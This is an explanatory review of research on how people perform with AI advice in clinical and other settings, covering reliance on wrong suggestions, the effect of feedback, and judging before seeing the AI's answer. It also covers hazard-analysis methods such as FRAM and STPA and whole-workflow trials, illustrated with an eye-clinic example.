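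If two inexperienced readers are each wrong on 80% of the same mammograms, both must be wrong on at least 60% of them, so a second reader would give patients little protection from the AI's errors. These percentages probably don't apply to everyday screening, because the AI suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, and the radiologists knew they were in a study. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) also found that wrong advice affected people's judgements about the guilt of fictional defendants.

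When operators agree with each other more often, a clinic has to check the cases where the AI was wrong to find out whether the change is an improvement.

### What 106 experiments found on average

In their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues drew 370 results from 106 experiments published up to June 2023. To compare results measured in different ways, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

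| Experiments | g compared with the better of the two alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain for creative tasks may be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave them separate parts of the task in advance, and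 these showed a small average gain that may also be due to chance.

Whether the person or the AI is stronger matters partly because a person checking a very accurate AI can introduce more errors than they fix. If the AI is right 98% of the time, a nurse who rejects 5% of its correct advice makes the final answers less accurate than the AI's own, even if the nurse catches every AI error.

Results varied widely around the average, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that 97.7% of the variation came from real differences between experiments rather than chance. The comparison is slightly unfair to teams, because a team has to beat whichever of the person or the AI scored higher alone, and that higher score is partly luck. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

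*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the experiments also mostly used older systems that sort cases into categories. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear overall effect. However, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a version of the meta-analysis that updates as new studies appear, still finds that people with AI do better than people alone but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever is better.

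An experiment with a newer model suggests why the gap persists. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on questions about general knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of questions, and the majority answer among people on 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so people had little to correct. A rule that chose between the two answers by confidence reached only 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The participants were not specialists, and experts would probably correct more of the model's errors. But GPT-5-mini was a small model, and a stronger one would leave less to correct.

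### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the meta-analysis gives too pessimistic a picture of people. They checked all 74 publications behind it for whether participants had a chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 publications told participants the correct answer after each case (outcome feedback).

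Someone without feedback sees what the AI recommends but never finds out whether it was right. They can't learn, for example, that the AI does badly on dark photographs, no matter how many cases they see. As before, the table gives g compared with the better of the person and the AI.

| Conditions | g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
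| Explanations but no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The difference was largest when the AI also explained its answers. This makes sense if explanations mainly help people see what to look for. People can learn from feedback which kinds of explanation go with right answers, but without it an explanation may only make the advice more convincing, as seems to have happened in the car experiment.

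The evidence is still weak. Only 24 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and the interval includes zero. No study compared the same task with and without feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways too. When Berger and colleagues checked each factor in the original meta-analysis alongside feedback, the direction of the effect stayed the same. In three studies with data on individual cases, they also found that participants moved towards a better AI over time only when they had useful information to learn from.

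Even if feedback works, the eye clinic would struggle to provide it. A specialist may take weeks to confirm a diagnosis, and the result may never reach the nurse. Patients the nurse does not refer usually get no specialist examination, so the nurse learns about false alarms but seldom about misses. A clinic could instead train nurses on old photographs with confirmed diagnoses, telling them the answer after each one.

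### The same AI, 140 radiologists

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) measured how the same AI affected individual radiologists, whereas the meta-analysis compares averages across groups of people. The study analysed data from 140 radiologists, 324 patient cases and 15 tasks, such as detecting a collapsed lung or a broken rib on a chest X-ray. For each task, the radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100 that the problem was present. The study treated the average probability given by five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer, and measured a radiologist's error as the distance from that average.

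Of the 140 radiologists, 107 read 30 cases with the AI and 30 different cases without it. The other 33 read the same 60 cases with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart. The benefit from the AI is a radiologist's error without it minus their error with it, so a positive number means the AI helped.

Averaged over all tasks, individual benefits ranged from −1.3 to +1.4 points. That range is substantial given that radiologists' errors without AI ranged only from about 6 to 14 points, with the middle half within 2 points of each other. On whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the AI's effect ranged from making one radiologist 8.9 points worse to making another 5.6 points better. Before calculating these ranges, Yu and colleagues moved each person's result towards the group average, by more when the result was uncertain, so that a few lucky or unlucky cases would not exaggerate the differences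 between people.

The half of the radiologists who benefited most improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36. Because these effects almost cancel out, a hospital that looked only at the group average would conclude that the AI made hardly any difference.

Yu and colleagues then tried to predict who would benefit, using years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, and previous use of AI tools, but none of these worked. When they combined all three to split the radiologists into two groups, the group predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points and the other by 0.09. Skill did not predict benefit either, and radiologists who were better without the AI generally stayed better with it.

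The mammogram experiment, in which experience gave some protection, measured how well people resisted wrong advice, whereas Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of advice that was mostly right. This difference may explain why the findings seem to conflict. An experienced radiologist may resist more of the AI's errors but also ignore more of its correct answers, and the two effects could cancel out.

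The size of the AI's own error had a clear effect.

| Distance of the AI's probability from the correct one | Average benefit to the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | +0.7 |
| 20 to 40 points | −1.5 |
| 40 to 60 points | −3.6 |
| 60 to 80 points | −6.6 |
| Over 80 points | −16.8 |

Errors above 80 points were very rare, affecting 371 of the radiologists' judgements, compared with about 176,000 in the top row. So the AI helped slightly in most cases and did a lot of harm in a few, which an average over all cases would hardly show. The trend also varied by task. For pneumonia, radiologists benefited more when the AI was less accurate, which nobody has explained.

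Radiologists improved by 2.7 points on average when the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too low, but got 2.9 points worse when it was too high by the same amount. Yu and colleagues warn against concluding that people handle low estimates better. The AI's estimate can be far too low only when the disease is fairly likely, and far too high only when the disease is fairly unlikely, so the two groups contain different patients.

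The AI was CheXpert, an older image-recognition model that performed about as well as qualified radiologists. It gave only probabilities, with no explanation or marked image. A newer system would make fewer large errors, but the experiment provides no evidence that people would respond more uniformly to the remaining errors.

### Why weaker radiologists only seemed to benefit more

Yu and colleagues showed that a statistical mistake explains why a simple analysis of the same data appears to confirm the natural expectation that AI helps weaker staff most. Any organisation could make the same mistake with its own records.

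Suppose two nurses both have a true average error of 10 points, and the AI has no effect on either of them. In a test without the AI, luck gives nurse A an error of 13 and nurse B an error of 7. With the AI, both have an error of 10. If the clinic subtracts one score from the other, the AI seems to have made nurse A 3 points better and nurse B 3 points worse. Both changes come from luck in the first test, but the clinic concludes that the AI helps weaker nurses and harms stronger ones.

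This happens because the clinic uses the score without AI twice, as its measure of skill and as the starting point for measuring benefit. A bad day makes a nurse look both less skilled and more likely to benefit. If the AI's real effect has nothing to do with skill, the apparent extra benefit for each extra point of error is

variance due to luck ÷ (variance due to luck + variance in true skill).

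If luck has a standard deviation of 1 point and true skill has one of 2 points, luck accounts for 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2 of the variance in scores. A nurse who scored 5 points worse than a colleague would then seem to gain 1 point more from the AI, even if the AI helped neither of them.

The solution, which Yu and colleagues call split sampling, is to measure skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, so that bad luck in the first set does not carry over. When they used the same cases for both measurements, each extra point of error seemed to add about 0.3 points of benefit, a highly significant result. They found no significant relationship when they used separate cases.

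Neither experience nor skill predicted which radiologists would benefit from the AI, so Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each radiologist's response to it directly, in realistic simulations with representative patients. The clinic could do the same with its nurses, but a few dozen cases per nurse would probably include too few large AI errors to show how each nurse handles them. The clinic would have to add such errors on purpose, much as Morey, Rayo and Woods did in an experiment with nurses.

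### When people have to ask for the advice

The radiologists all saw the same AI probability for the same X-ray, but people who talk to a language model influence the advice they receive by deciding what to tell it. In the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues, two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain to the model. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

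Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's answers. One deliberately held back information to test the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had chosen at random from the model's list.

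Testing with real people is slow, so developers often use a second language model to play the user. Bean and colleagues also tried this, giving the simulated patients the same scenarios and questions.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

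The simulation showed that accuracy in naming conditions falls when a user has to describe the problem, but it greatly underestimated the fall. It showed no fall in accuracy on the level of care, although real people did worse than the models alone. It also failed to reproduce the differences between people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right level of care in either all ten attempts or none. The simulated results were only weakly related to real people's results on the level of care and not related at all on naming conditions, so a developer could not have used them to find out which scenarios would cause trouble.

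Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. Today's models generate better questions and may get more information from hesitant users, and newer models might simulate patients more realistically. But before replacing real users with simulated ones, a developer would have to show that the two give similar results.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If AI advice leads people to make the same errors, a simple remedy is to have each person record a judgement before seeing the advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports the best test of this with professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight gave provisional answers before seeing the AI's, and could then change their own.

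The table gives accuracy for the findings on which experts usually agree, where the correct answer is most certain.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Own judgement first | 94% | 66% |

Judging first made people less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. This raised accuracy by 4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 2 points when the AI was right, so on these figures, judging first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than a third of cases. The AI was right 94% of the time, and the radiologists who judged first were slightly less accurate overall, at 90% compared with 91%. With only 19 participants, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

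The radiologists who judged first rarely changed their minds, so the AI did little to help or harm their judgements. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. They also found the AI less useful, although recording a first judgement did not take them noticeably longer.

Average accuracy does not measure everything an independent judgement offers. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start agreed more with each other (a score of 0.55 compared with 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A clinic that relies on a second nurse to catch errors may prefer slightly lower accuracy from each nurse if it makes them less likely to make the same errors. The recorded judgements would also show how often the nurse and the AI are wrong about the same patients, which the clinic needs to know to choose a good design.

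More recent trials with doctors used language models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked on written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors the same kind of cases but set up GPT-4 to compare its assessment with the doctor's and comment on where they differed. The doctors scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% for doctors' answers without AI. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Neither group scored higher than the AI alone, which scored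 between 87% and 90%, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

Everett and colleagues also found that a doctor's answers could influence the AI's. Doctors who answered first then pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases sampled, compared with 3% of cases when it had not seen the doctor's answers. A clinic can prevent this by running the AI before anyone enters a judgement and hiding the output until the nurse has answered.

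Cognitive forcing measures make people think before they accept advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises evidence that they reduced over-reliance more reliably than explanations did in simple one-off decisions. But in an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three versions all failed, especially among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. The same measure can therefore work for one nurse and not for another. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that the most effective measures are often the most frustrating, so staff may look for ways around them.

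### Warnings, explanations and smaller tasks

Telling people that the AI makes mistakes takes much less effort than changing how they work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which participants classified cases with help from an AI that made a systematic error. In two, warned participants followed the AI's wrong advice less often. In the third, warned participants still followed the wrong advice, but were less likely to repeat the AI's error later when working alone. Switching off a faulty AI may therefore not remove all of its errors from the workflow, because people who were not warned can keep making them.

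Explanations help mainly when they make an answer easy to check. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. If an eye-clinic AI marks the damaged spot on the photograph, the nurse can check its answer in seconds, but a paragraph of reasoning about the patient's overall risk may take longer to check than the photograph.

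Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of help on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. One showed people the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. But it rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestion was right and by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Seeing a second option did not clearly help people notice that the first was wrong.

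In the other test, the model divided each question into smaller ones and gave people the ones it was unsure about. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual searches, where each part has an answer that someone can look up. It made no difference in detecting deception. The smaller questions asked what a conversation was about, and people who answered them correctly still could not tell whether the AI was deceiving anyone.

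## How can risky combinations be found before anyone runs a trial?

Every experiment on reliance described so far needed people, a working AI and a set of cases. A clinic can begin earlier, while it is still choosing a system and deciding who does which step, by checking the planned workflow on paper for ways it could harm a patient. Engineers call this hazard analysis. They use fault trees, one of the older methods, to trace harm back to parts that fail. Two newer methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), also cover harm that arises when every part works as intended.

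### What a fault tree leaves out

An analyst drawing a fault tree puts the harm at the top, such as "a patient with the disease gets no referral", and the failures that could cause it below, joined by "and" or "or". In the eye clinic, the camera might break without anyone noticing, or the AI and the nurse might both miss the disease. The analyst can calculate a probability for the harm from the probability of each failure, but the answer will be too low if the AI and the nurse tend to miss the same patients.

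A photograph that is slightly dim but good enough to pass is not a failure, so it has no place in the tree. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that the older methods depend on components behaving the same in the whole system as they do alone. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software was designed to switch off the engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software's requirements did not mention it, so the software switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface even though no component had failed.

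In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) reviewed standards, textbooks and research on evaluating risk, and found no formula with a term for how people, technology and organisation interact. They describe how a minor sensor glitch that affects an AI's output can combine with an operator's slight doubt and lead the operator to ignore a critical warning. Neither the glitch nor the doubt would look serious in a list of failures.

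### How FRAM works

In FRAM, analysts describe a workflow as a set of activities, called functions, such as photographing an eye or deciding on a referral. They then ask what happens when several functions are at the edge of their acceptable range at once. According to guidance from ICAO (2024), the United Nations aviation agency, FRAM began as a way to investigate accidents, but analysts can also use it to anticipate problems.

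Hollnagel, in *FRAM*, bases the method on four principles:

- **Equivalence of failures and successes.** Both come from the same everyday work. A nurse who decides quickly gets most patients through on time and occasionally misses something.
- **Approximate adjustments.** Instructions never cover every situation, so people adapt their work to the time, information and equipment they have.
- **Emergence.** Some outcomes come from a passing combination of conditions, and an investigator may find no single cause afterwards.
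- **Functional resonance.** The ordinary variation of several functions can coincide and produce an effect much larger than any one of them would. The variation is not purely random, because people use recognisable shortcuts, so an analyst can anticipate some of these combinations.

The first step of the analysis is to list the functions and describe each by up to six aspects. The table shows these aspects for the nurse's decision.

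| Aspect | Meaning | The nurse's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it transforms | The AI's score appears on the screen |
| Output | The result | Refer or do not refer |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function starts | The patient's notes are open |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | The nurse's time |
| Control | What supervises or regulates the function | The clinic's referral rules |
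| Time | Limits on when it happens or how long it takes | Before the patient goes home |

A precondition, unlike an input, does not start a function. The notes may be open all morning, but the nurse begins when the score arrives. Hollnagel (2017), in *First steps*, also separates resources, which a function consumes, from conditions such as skill, which must be present but do not run out. In the clinic, a long queue reduces the nurse's time per patient but does not affect the nurse's training.

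The output of one function becomes an aspect of another, and these links show where variation can spread. In the second step, the analyst describes how each output varies, usually in timing (too early, on time, too late or not at all) and precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise). In the third, the analyst works out how the variation combines in a particular situation, which FRAM users call an instantiation. In the fourth, the analyst decides how to monitor and manage that variation.

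### A dim image, a borderline score and a busy nurse

Suppose a patient's photograph should score 55, and the AI raises an alert above 52. The technician is in a hurry and takes a slightly dim photograph, which is still sharp enough to pass. The AI scores it 50, which is 5 points too low but within its 10-point error limit, so it raises no alert. On a quiet day, the nurse would look closely at any photograph scoring between 45 and 60, but today the waiting room is full and the nurse looks closely only at those with alerts. The patient goes home without a referral.

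The nurse's hurry removes a check that usually corrects a low score. The formula for adding deviations would miss this because the hurry adds no points to the score itself. A FRAM model would link the score to the nurse's decision and the queue to the nurse's time, so the analyst could see that the check is lost on the days when it is most likely to matter.

FRAM identifies which combination to count, but not how common it is. Suppose 10% of photographs are dim, 10% of patients have borderline scores and the nurse is rushed for 20% of patients. If these are independent, all three coincide for 20 patients in 10,000. But a full waiting room hurries the technician as well as the nurse, so dim photographs are more likely when the nurse is rushed. If half of all dim photographs come from rushed periods, the number rises to 50, even though dim photographs, borderline scores and rushed periods are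 each no more common than before.

### Putting numbers on the links

Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino (2017), in *A Monte Carlo evolution of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, turned these descriptions into scores. An output gets 1 for timing if it is on time, 2 if it is too early, 3 if it is too late and 4 if it never arrives. For precision, it gets 1 if it is precise, 2 if acceptable, 3 if imprecise and 4 if wrong. The score for a link between two functions is then

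timing × precision × effect on timing × effect on precision × scenario factor.

Each effect is 2 if the link amplifies variation in the next function, 1 if it leaves the variation unchanged and 0.5 if it damps the variation. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) gives an example of damping in which an unstable system feeds into one that applies hysteresis, which ignores small changes in its input. Two unstable systems in a row may instead amplify variation. The scenario factor is higher when conditions such as workload are bad and the function producing the output is sensitive to them.

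Because outputs vary, experts estimate how likely each function is to get each timing and precision score. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws scores at random many times. Patriarca and colleagues used 1,000 draws and called a link critical if its score was above 24 in more than 5% of them. They chose 24 by multiplying the scores for an output that is too late (3) and only acceptable in precision (2), a link that amplifies variation (2), and a moderately difficult scenario (2).

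In the clinic, the nurse also looks at the technician's photograph. Suppose it arrives late 20% of the time and on time otherwise, and that it is precise 70% of the time, acceptable 25% and imprecise 5%. A late photograph leaves the nurse less time and a less precise one is harder to read, so the effects of timing and precision are both 2. On an ordinary day, with a scenario factor of 1, only a late and imprecise photograph scores above 24 (3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36), which happens 1% of the time. On a busy day, with a factor of 2, a late and acceptable photograph scores 48, and the share of photographs scoring above 24 rises to 6%. This makes the link critical, even though the technician's probabilities have not changed.

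### The runway example

Patriarca and colleagues applied the method to runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly in a runway's protected area. Three experts set the scores for functions such as issuing clearances, maintaining radio contact and starting to cross a runway. The researchers compared six scenarios that differed in the air traffic controller's condition (including workload and tiredness) and whether an outside disruption, such as a blackout, occurred. The table gives the share of draws above 24 for two links.

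| Scenario | Effect of controller's condition on variation | Outside disruption | Radio equipment to conversation | Conversation to crossing the runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Low | No | 0.1% | 27.5% |
| 3 | High | No | 0.1% | 27.5% |
| 4 | None | Yes | 15.8% | 27.5% |
| 5 | Low | Yes | 15.8% | 27.5% |
| 6 | High | Yes | 15.8% | 77.0% |

The conversation between pilot and controller was the weak point. Its link to crossing the runway was harmless in the best scenario, critical in the next four, and far worse when a controller in poor condition also faced a disruption. The share of combinations scoring above 24 changes in jumps, probably because the scores are whole numbers and a worse scenario doesn't affect the share until it pushes another combination past that threshold. Patriarca and colleagues recommended monitoring radio communication, such as whether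 controllers use standard phrases and complete call signs.

These percentages come from the experts' judgements and don't predict how often incursions happen. Patriarca and colleagues wrote that real data could help validate the method. A single judgement can also change the result. If an expert decided that a dim photograph doesn't affect the precision of the nurse's decision, the clinic's link would exceed 24 only 1% of the time on a busy day and would no longer be critical.

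A bigger problem for the clinic is that the calculation scores each link separately. Suppose the photograph, the AI's score and the nurse's decision are all on time but only acceptable, every link amplifies imprecision, and the scenario factor is 2. Each link then scores 1 × 2 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 8, a third of the threshold. Patriarca and colleagues look for dangerous chains by joining links that are already critical, so their method would not flag this one. The scores can help a clinic choose which links to watch, but somebody still has to describe what happens to a patient through the whole workflow, as in the dim photograph example.

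### Unsafe actions: STPA

An analyst using STPA starts from the harm, as with a fault tree, but looks for unsafe decisions and commands instead of broken parts. Leveson and Thomas divide the work into four steps. The first is to name the losses to prevent, such as a patient going blind, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a patient who needs treatment leaving without a referral. The second is to draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get. In the clinic, a manager sets staffing and the AI's threshold, the nurse decides on referrals, and both should get the specialists' diagnoses as feedback.

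The third step is to go through every control action and ask how it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four ways.

| How the action is unsafe | Example in the clinic |
|---|---|
| Someone does not take it | The nurse does not refer a patient who has the disease but no alert |
| Someone takes it in the wrong situation | The nurse refers healthy patients when specialist appointments are scarce |
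| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse decides before a clearer photograph arrives |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The manager ends extra checks a day after a software update |

In the fourth step, the analyst works out why each unsafe action might happen, including reasons that involve no failure. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the small dip of the nose that pilots feel when an aircraft stops, so they braked longer and harder than necessary. The best solution was to add the missing feedback rather than blame the pilots or buy stronger pedals.

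The clinic's nurse lacks feedback too, because a score of 50 from a dim photograph looks the same on the screen as a score of 50 from a clear one. The analyst can require the screen to show a warning beside any score from a dim photograph. The developers can add the warning before the clinic sees its first patient, and a trial of the whole workflow can check whether busy nurses notice it.

STPA is a worst-case method. The analyst records a missed referral as unsafe even if a second nurse reviews the case, because the second nurse may miss it too. This avoids relying on an untested safeguard, but it gives the clinic no estimate of how often the problem will occur. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They advocate the method and give no figures in the handbook, so the claim needs some caution. Fault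 trees are still useful for parts that fail at known rates, such as cameras and servers.

FRAM and STPA would probably help the clinic find different parts of the same problem. An analyst using STPA finds the missing warning by asking what the nurse needs to know. FRAM is more likely to help the analyst notice that time pressure from the waiting room affects both the technician and the nurse at once, which a diagram of commands and feedback might not show.

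### Work as documented and work as done

All of this depends on an accurate description of the work. Safety researchers distinguish work as documented (usually called "work as imagined") from work as done. The clinic's procedure may require the nurse to examine every photograph, while in practice nurses examine those with high scores and glance at the rest. An analyst who read only the procedure would assume the nurse had a good chance of catching the AI's low score.

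*How to Ensure Referral and Uptake for COPD Rehabilitation* examines why most patients with this chronic lung disease did not get a referral to rehabilitation. It argues that complex work always differs from the plan because no plan can specify everything. *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* makes the same point about technology, which developers often design for the documented procedure. Its FRAM model of wound care is based on 28 observations in a hospital.

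An analyst planning a new AI system cannot yet observe how people will work with it. Watching the present workflow shows which shortcuts people take now, and interviews may suggest which ones they would take if the system showed them a score. The analyst may expect a nurse to stop examining photographs that have no alert, but this is a guess until someone tests it.

Analysts may also model the same clinic differently, because they decide where the workflow begins, which functions to include and what counts as acceptable. Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, advises against using FRAM without knowing its theory, but training is unlikely to remove these differences. The clinic could ask two groups to analyse the workflow separately and then compare their lists of risky combinations, much as a noise audit compares underwriters' judgements. FRAM's predictions have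 rarely been formally tested, so the listed combinations are best treated as possible risks to test.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied FRAM to AI coding agents and found that they broke its usual assumption that technology varies little. The clinic should therefore describe its AI's variation from repeated runs and from photographs of different quality, instead of entering the AI as always precise and on time. The Monte Carlo version allows this because Patriarca and colleagues set the variation of each function individually.

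### The case for keeping some variation

Variation can cause errors, but researchers in resilience engineering, who study how organisations keep working under changing conditions, think it also helps work succeed. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *An Application of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to Risk Assessment* (2013) describes failures as coming from the same adaptations that people need to make to cope with a complex world. In *Where the rubber meets the road*, Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel add that most adjustments end well and look correct in hindsight, while the few that end badly look like errors. An investigator who studies only bad outcomes therefore misses the times when the same shortcut helped.

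In *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) studied a 20-bed intensive care unit in England. Over about nine months, a team that included the unit's clinicians modelled how staff give drugs through a drip, using 38 functions. Ideally, a nurse works from a complete written prescription, which provides the details and leaves a clear record. In an emergency, a doctor may give a spoken order so that the patient gets the drug sooner, and write it down later. Allowing only written orders would make the hospital's records more consistent, but some patients would wait for urgent treatment.

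The staff also varied in how thoroughly they double-checked drugs, and sometimes used a drip site with early signs of infection. Furniss and colleagues chose not to label this variation good or bad. Their study shows why staff adapt, but not that each adaptation was the best choice.

The argument is strongest when people vary because their circumstances vary. It is a much weaker defense of the insurance underwriters, who priced identical cases very differently. A technician who retakes a dim photograph even though it meets the limit, or a nurse who ignores a low score because a cataract clouded the image, is responding to a real problem with the image. But when a nurse gives different answers to the same photograph and notes on two ordinary days, nothing in the case explains the difference. If the clinic made every nurse follow the score, it would remove both kinds of variation, including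 the corrections that catch some of the AI's errors.

*Introduction to FRAM* says the aim is to damp variation that may lead to unwanted outcomes and amplify variation that may lead to wanted ones. For the clinic, that could mean giving technicians time to retake dim photographs and protecting a few minutes for borderline patients when the waiting room is full, though both measures take staff time.

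## What should a trial of the whole workflow vary, measure and count?

A hazard analysis lists suspected problems, such as a dim photograph, a borderline score and a busy nurse coinciding. To find out which of them lead to wrong referrals, the clinic can run a whole-workflow trial, in which real operators use the AI on prepared cases before any patient depends on the result. A trial can be falsely reassuring, for example if it includes few cases that the AI gets wrong, or if only the most careful nurses take part.

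### Joint Activity Testing

Since 2020, Morey, Rayo and Woods have developed Joint Activity Testing, a method that measures how people perform with an AI when its own performance is good, moderate and poor. Their article *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed 10 historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others.

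Participants worked under four conditions: with no AI help, with the AI's percentage estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with AI notes marking the relevant data, and with both. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

These percentages are changes relative to how well participants distinguished emergency patients from the others without AI. Suppose that, without AI, their average concern rating was 7 for emergency patients and 4 for the others, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. At 100% worse, the gap disappears and the ratings no longer distinguish the two groups. At 120% worse, the gap is −0.6, so participants worry slightly more about the patients who are safe. These figures are for the extremes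 of the AI's performance, and the effect of an ordinary prediction lies somewhere between them.

Participants could see each patient's vital signs and lab results in every condition, so they had the evidence to overrule a bad prediction. Adding the notes to the percentage made no significant difference. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo attributes this to the display, where the prediction appeared as a solid red bar that overwhelmed everything else. (The university gives rounder figures for the main result, 50% to 60% better and over 100% worse.)

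The nurses consistently got some cases wrong when the AI gave a misleading prediction, even though they handled those cases easily without it. Separate tests of the nurses and the AI would have missed this. Anyone comparing the two sets of results would have seen the AI do badly on cases the nurses found easy, and would have expected each to cover for the other.

### Separate results for strong, mediocre and poor AI performance

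A trial's average result depends on how many of its cases the AI handles badly, and the trial's designers choose that number. Suppose the eye clinic's nurses make the right referral decision for 80% of patients without the AI, and the trial gives these results with it.

| AI's performance on the case | Right decisions with AI | Share of patients, clinic 1 | Share of patients, clinic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
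| Strong | 92% | 85% | 50% |
| Mediocre | 80% | 10% | 25% |
| Poor | 40% | 5% | 25% |
| **All cases** | | **88.2% right** | **76.0% right** |

The AI raises accuracy by 8 points at the first clinic and lowers it by 4 at the second, which perhaps has an older camera. The nurses at both clinics respond to the AI in the same way. A single average from the first clinic would mislead the second, but each clinic could use three separate results to calculate its own average.

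A recent trial with specialists shows the same pattern in real data. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians judged the likely cause of patients' hoarseness from voice recordings, before anyone had looked at the larynx. Their accuracy across seven categories rose from 49.8% to 56.8% when they reviewed their answers with an AI's assessment. It rose by 14.7 points when the AI was right and fell by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. The AI was right in 67% of the judgements, so the weighted average of the two changes is the overall gain of 7 points. If the AI had been right in only 37% and clinicians had responded in the same way, the gain would have been zero.

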